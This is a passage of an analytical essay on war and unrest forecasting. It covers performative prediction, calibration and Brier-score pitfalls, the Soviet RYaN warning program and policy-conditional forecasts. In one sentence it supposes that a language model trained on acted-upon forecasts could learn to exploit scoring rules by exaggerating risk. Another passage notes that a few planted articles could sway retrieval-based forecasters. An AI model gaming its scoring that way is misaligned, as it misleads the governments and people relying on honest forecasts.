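Such a system is hard to judge, because a question can be worth asking even if the danger never materializes. Researchers could give it only the news available before a past surprise, such as Ethiopia's attack on Tigray in November 2020, and see whether it raises the possibility. They would have to limit how many dangers it can list, since a list of 10,000 would include almost anything. They should also compare its list with those that analysts wrote at the time. As in any test on past events, they would have to include quiet periods and prevent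 leakage.

The value of information could help researchers judge forecasting questions, but it is biased against the dangers that this kind of system is meant to find. McCaslin and colleagues' measure gives a low value to any event that raters consider very unlikely, however much it would change their minds, so a question about a danger that nobody takes seriously will score badly.

Weighting probabilities by the size of the loss would correct part of this bias. Suppose the answer to one question could raise the chance of a border clash, with a loss of 10, from 30% to 60%. The answer to another could raise the chance of nuclear war, with a loss of 100,000, from 0.1% to 0.2%. The first answer would increase the expected loss by 3 and the second by 100, so the second question deserves more attention even though its probability rises by only 0.1 percentage points. Probabilities this small cannot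 be checked, so an agency should use such a ranking to decide what its analysts investigate, not whether to mobilize.

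## Forecasts that change what they predict

A performative forecast changes the probability of the event it predicts, because people act on it. Unlike a forecast of rain, a forecast of war can affect whether the event happens, since leaders may respond by sending envoys or mobilizing troops. Similarly, when a forecasting system ranks a danger highly, analysts who investigate it may help to prevent it, and the forecast then looks wrong.

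In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could publish an accurate economic forecast, because the forecast would itself alter economic activity. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered him in the 1950s by showing that a correct public forecast always exists if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). Governments often respond in jumps, because decisions such as whether to mobilize are all-or-nothing.

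### When no forecast is correct, and when two are

Suppose that a government acts whenever a model puts the chance of war at 50% or more. The result depends on what the action does:

| Government's response to a high forecast | Risk of war if the forecast is below 50% | Risk of war if the forecast is 50% or more | Forecasts that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention, such as mediation | 70% | 10% | None |
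| Mobilization, which alarms the neighbor | 20% | 80% | 20% and 80% |

If the forecast is 70% and the government responds with prevention, the risk falls to 10%. If the forecast is 10%, the government doesn't act and the risk stays at 70%. Any other forecast would also be wrong, because the actual risk is always either 10% or 70%.

A gradual response would solve this. If the government increased its efforts steadily with the forecast, so that the risk fell from 70% at a forecast of 0% to 10% at a forecast of 100%, a forecast of about 44% would be correct.

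Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who may randomize can always be very nearly calibrated, however abruptly people respond to the forecasts. In the prevention example, the forecaster could announce 49% in two-thirds of crises and 50% in the rest. War would follow 70% of the 49% forecasts and 10% of the 50% forecasts, for an overall rate of 50%. Anyone who grouped these forecasts as "about 50%" would find them perfectly calibrated. But they would be useless to the government, because the actual risk would never be near 50% and chance would decide which countries got help.

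If the government responds to a forecast of war by mobilizing, it may help cause the war, and this danger is harder to detect. Suppose that across 100 similar crises, a model that gives an 80% chance of war each time would be followed by about 80 wars, while one that gives 20% would be followed by about 20. Both models would be perfectly calibrated, with an expected Brier score of 0.16. The first model may therefore be causing 60 of the wars it appears to predict, and its record would not show this.

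### Stable forecasts and good ones

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues built this feedback into the theory of machine learning. Researchers normally judge a model on data that would be the same whichever model they tested. In the new framework, the data depend on the model that people are using. If θ stands for a model's settings, D(θ) stands for the data that arise once people act on its forecasts, and the researchers judge the model by its

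performative risk = average error of model θ on the data D(θ)

A model θ is stable if no other model has a lower error on D(θ), the data that the use of θ helped to produce. It is optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's error on the data that its own use would produce.

Stability is fairly easy to check. Researchers collect data while people are using the model, train a new model on those data and see whether it does better. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), some researchers aim for stability as a substitute for optimality, partly because it is easier to achieve. Optimality depends on what would have happened if people had used a different model, as *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) points out. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers. The model that announces 80% is stable, so retraining it on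 data collected during its use would produce 80% again.

A stable forecast can even be the least accurate one available. Suppose a rebel group responds to the forecast in such a way that the chance of war always equals the announced probability. A forecast of 50% is then perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.25, the worst of any possible forecast. A forecast of 0% would also come true, but it would score a perfect zero and prevent the war. Perdomo proves that forecasts can pass very demanding tests of calibration and still have this flaw. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) leaves open when stable models are also optimal in realistic settings.

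A more accurate forecast can also lead to more wars. If mobilization raised the risk to 95% rather than 80%, the forecast of 95% would have a Brier score of 0.0475, much better than the 0.16 for the forecast of 20%. A government that chose its model by accuracy alone would pick the one that leads to almost five times as many wars.

The Brier score can also reward dishonesty if the forecast affects the outcome. Suppose that the chance of war is 40% plus half of the announced probability. An announcement of 80% is accurate, because it makes the chance of war 80%, and its expected score is 0.16. An announcement of 100% exaggerates the risk, because it raises the chance only to 90%, but its expected score is better, at 0.10. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that every scoring rule of this kind sometimes rewards an inaccurate forecast even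 though an accurate one exists. A language model might learn to exploit this if it is trained on the results of forecasts that governments act on, but it can't learn to do so from past events, because its answers can't change what happened.

### The Soviet RYaN program

The Soviet warning program RYaN, named after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack," may have increased the danger it was supposed to detect. According to a CIA study (1997), Soviet intelligence services went on alert in 1981 to watch for American preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?* (Colom Piella, 2024) describes the program's list of signs, which included changes in politicians' schedules, troop movements, blood donation drives, new shelters, transfers of money to neutral countries and the slaughter of livestock.

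In February 1983 the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence agency, ordered its officers abroad to look for evidence of an attack. In March it warned them that the United States might disguise its preparations as an exercise. That November, NATO practiced the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert.

The Soviet Union also had a computer model, which the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1990) describes in *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a top-secret report that the US government partly declassified in 2015. The KGB began using the model in 1979, and about 200 employees fed it data. It combined 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors into a score for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. Soviet experts considered 60 enough to be safe from a first strike but preferred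 70 for a margin of safety. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45, and they regarded 40 as the critical threshold. The KGB reportedly sent the results to the Politburo, the country's top leadership, once a month.

This number measured strength rather than the probability of an event, but it carried the same danger as the forecast that triggers mobilization. Soviet military doctrine stressed the advantage of launching nuclear weapons first. If leaders had read a drop in the number as a sign of imminent attack, they might have prepared to strike, which would have alarmed NATO and made war more likely. The declassified text includes a statement that the Soviet Union would attack within weeks of falling below 40. Censors removed the words just before it, so readers can't tell who made the claim or how reliable the source was.

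The board could not tell how much the model influenced the Politburo, and found no evidence that Soviet leaders had based any contingency plans on it. It suspected that the model's numbers appealed to these leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. The board was more confident that their fear was real. In 1984, US intelligence agencies had dismissed Soviet talk of war as propaganda. The board thought the agencies should also have considered how much harm would follow if they were wrong. The CIA study also concludes that genuine fear explains the talk of war better than propaganda does.

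Colom Piella disputes the program's role in 1983. Using files from the Stasi, East Germany's security service, he argues that RYaN began in 1979 as research into using computers in intelligence, did not start operating until 1984 and may never have worked fully. He also thinks the American board confused RYaN with a separate computer system, the model of relative strength. Much of what the West knew about RYaN came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain. The National Security Archive notes that Gordievsky said there was a computer in the Soviet defense ministry, whereas Colom Piella says RYaN's computers were at KGB headquarters.

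The Stasi files support part of this. Wolf (1984), in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*, records that the KGB created a special RYaN division only in July 1984, eight months after Able Archer, and was still revising its list of signs. The list in the Wilson Center Digital Archive dates from November 1984. The blog Unredacted (2014) cites concern in the files about a lack of "clear-headedness" as evidence that RYaN increased the danger of nuclear war. This evidence is weak, because Wolf's note mentions clear-headedness as a requirement for training the new staff.

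Colom Piella goes too far when he concludes that there was no nuclear crisis in 1983. Officers abroad were already looking for signs of attack, and he acknowledges that nobody has satisfactorily explained some of the Soviet military movements during the exercise. Soviet leaders could have been alarmed without a working computer system. Most Soviet records remain secret, so the evidence shows neither that a model nearly caused a war nor that it had no influence.

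RYaN's design was dangerous even if its influence was small. Surprise attacks are so rare that even good warning signs would nearly always turn out to be false alarms. An agency that demands reports of such signs will receive many, and frightened leaders may take the number of reports as confirmation that an attack is coming.

### Crackdowns and unwanted attention

A forecast of unrest may tempt a government to attack its opponents before they do anything. Corrado Scognamillo of the UN Development Programme told The Economist that some regimes will respond to such forecasts by cracking down, whether or not the forecasts are right. A crackdown could provoke the unrest it was supposed to prevent, as the torture of teenagers in Syria did in 2011. It could also make the forecast appear correct even if there is no uprising. If soldiers respond to a forecast of attacks on civilians by shooting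 protesters, the killings count as a correct prediction.

Scognamillo also warned that forecasts may draw unwelcome attention to people who have just become vulnerable. A detailed map of where displaced families will go could help an aid agency deliver food, but it could also help an armed group find them. The International Organization for Migration published its forecast of displacement in Somalia at reduced spatial resolution. A coarser map protects people only if hostile groups can't get the detailed version, and it is less useful to local charities that can't get the detailed version either.

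Rostami-Tabar and colleagues suggest comparing the harm that publishing a forecast could cause with the harm that keeping it secret could cause. Secrecy can keep families from learning that fighting is likely in time to leave, while their government, which may be planning the violence, already knows.

### False signals

Adversaries can also change a forecast by manipulating the information it uses. Jack Rooney, who runs an intelligence firm in Dubai, told The Economist that widespread disinformation is making social media less useful for forecasting conflict. His firm instead collects data from a network of human sources, and some defense ministries plan to feed these data into their own models. Relying on human sources makes mass manipulation harder, although the sources can also lie.

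An adversary might hide its preparations, or it might leave them visible and create so many false alarms that leaders stop listening. In the earlier example, 14% of the conflict model's 575 alarms were correct. If fake posts set off 575 more alarms, all of them false, that share would fall to 7%.

Forecasting systems that search huge news archives may be easier to fool than they seem. Chandak and colleagues found that their models gained little from reading more than five passages per question. An adversary could therefore influence such a system by getting just a few false articles ranked among the most relevant.

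The KGB also worried about deception. According to Wolf, one of its generals warned against being misled by a large number of signs and wanted to keep only those that an attacker could not do without. An army can easily post false messages, but it can't invade without moving fuel. It also moves fuel for large exercises, though, so a sign that is hard to fake can still be ambiguous. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend comparing the outputs of several models and treating them as data for analysts rather than finished intelligence. Comparing models helps only if they use different sources, since one successful deception could otherwise distort all their outputs.

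### Successful warnings that look like false alarms

A good warning can ruin a model's record. Suppose that a model correctly estimates a 70% risk of war without prevention in each of 100 crises. The government acts every time, and only 10 wars follow. The average Brier score is

0.1 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.45

This score is much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. If the government had ignored every warning, about 70 wars would have occurred and the model would have scored 0.21. The model looks inaccurate because the government acted on its warnings and prevented wars.

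Retraining makes this worse. A model retrained on these 100 crises will learn that the same warning signs lead to war only 10% of the time. It will then forecast 10%, the government will do nothing, and 70 of the next 100 crises will lead to war. After another round of training, the forecast will return to 70%, and the cycle will start again.

The forecasts may settle if the government's response is gradual. In the example where prevention increases steadily with the forecast, the risk is 70% minus 0.6 times the forecast. Starting from 70%, successive rounds of retraining give 28%, 53%, 38% and 47%, and the forecast approaches 44%. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies equations of this kind, which settle whenever a one-point change in the forecast changes the risk by less than one point. He also shows that a strong enough penalty on large predictions makes retraining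 settle even when people respond more strongly. The resulting numbers are no longer correct forecasts, but they still rank cases by their underlying danger if people respond to forecasts in the same way everywhere.

Even a forecast that has settled can mislead. The 44% is correct only because the government is already doing some prevention. A finance minister who mistook it for the risk without prevention might cut the prevention budget, and the risk would rise toward 70%.

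### Forecasts that depend on the policy

The clearest remedy is to forecast the outcome of each policy separately. In the prevention example, the model would report a 70% risk of war if the government does nothing and a 10% risk if it acts. Both numbers can be correct, as long as the forecast affects events only through that decision. They are also more useful than a single probability. Under the cost-loss rule, an action that cuts the risk by 60 percentage points is worth taking if it costs less than 60% of the loss from war. In the mobilization example, separate forecasts would show that mobilizing adds 60 points to the risk, so the government should mobilize only if doing so would make a war much less damaging.

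Historical records can easily give the wrong estimate of a decision's effect, because governments act on what they expect to happen. Suppose a government mobilizes only when its spies report that an attack is coming, and mobilizing has no effect on whether the attack happens. War might follow 80% of mobilizations and 20% of other crises, the same numbers as in the example where mobilization causes most of the wars. A model trained only on the records could not distinguish the two situations, and a leader who trusted it might leave the country undefended. To avoid this, researchers would have to record what the government knew when it decided, which is often secret.

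Policy forecasts are still the right kind for a leader to ask for, even though they are as hard to check as other conditional forecasts.

### Restricted release and held-out comparisons

Keeping a forecast secret prevents adversaries, investors and repressive governments from reacting to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public forecasts from private ones, which have no effect on events. But a secret forecast given to a president isn't private in this sense, because the president can act on it, so secrecy wouldn't prevent the wars in the mobilization example. Secrecy would also keep outsiders from checking the model's accuracy, although an agency could reduce this problem by publishing its forecasts once the events were over.

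Researchers can sometimes measure how strongly forecasts affect events. Hardt shows that, under his assumptions, two rounds of retraining are enough. In the example of gradual prevention, the forecasts went from 70% to 28% to 53%, so the effect of the forecast on the risk is

(53.2 − 28) / (28 − 70) = −0.6

and the risk without prevention is 28 + 0.6 × 70 = 70%. With 100 similar crises in each round, chance could easily put the estimated effect anywhere between −0.3 and −0.9. The method also assumes that the underlying danger and people's responses stay the same between rounds, which is unlikely in world politics.

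Held-out comparisons require fewer assumptions. An agency could choose some cases at random, withhold their forecasts from all officials, and later compare the outcomes with those in similar cases where officials saw the forecasts. The withheld forecasts would give a fair measure of the model's accuracy, and the difference between the groups would show how the forecasts affected outcomes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) cites work on estimating such effects without randomizing, which would be useful where an experiment is impossible.

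No government should withhold a credible warning of war for the sake of an experiment. But if a model flags 40 districts and a ministry has only enough mediators for 20, the ministry could choose the 20 by lot and compare the two groups without reducing the total amount of help. If mediation cut the chance of local violence from 20% to 10%, researchers would need about 200 districts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. To detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% in the risk of a new war, they would need about 4,700 cases in each group. Such comparisons can therefore improve forecasts of frequent local violence, but there are too few wars between states to show whether a model is preventing them or helping to cause them.
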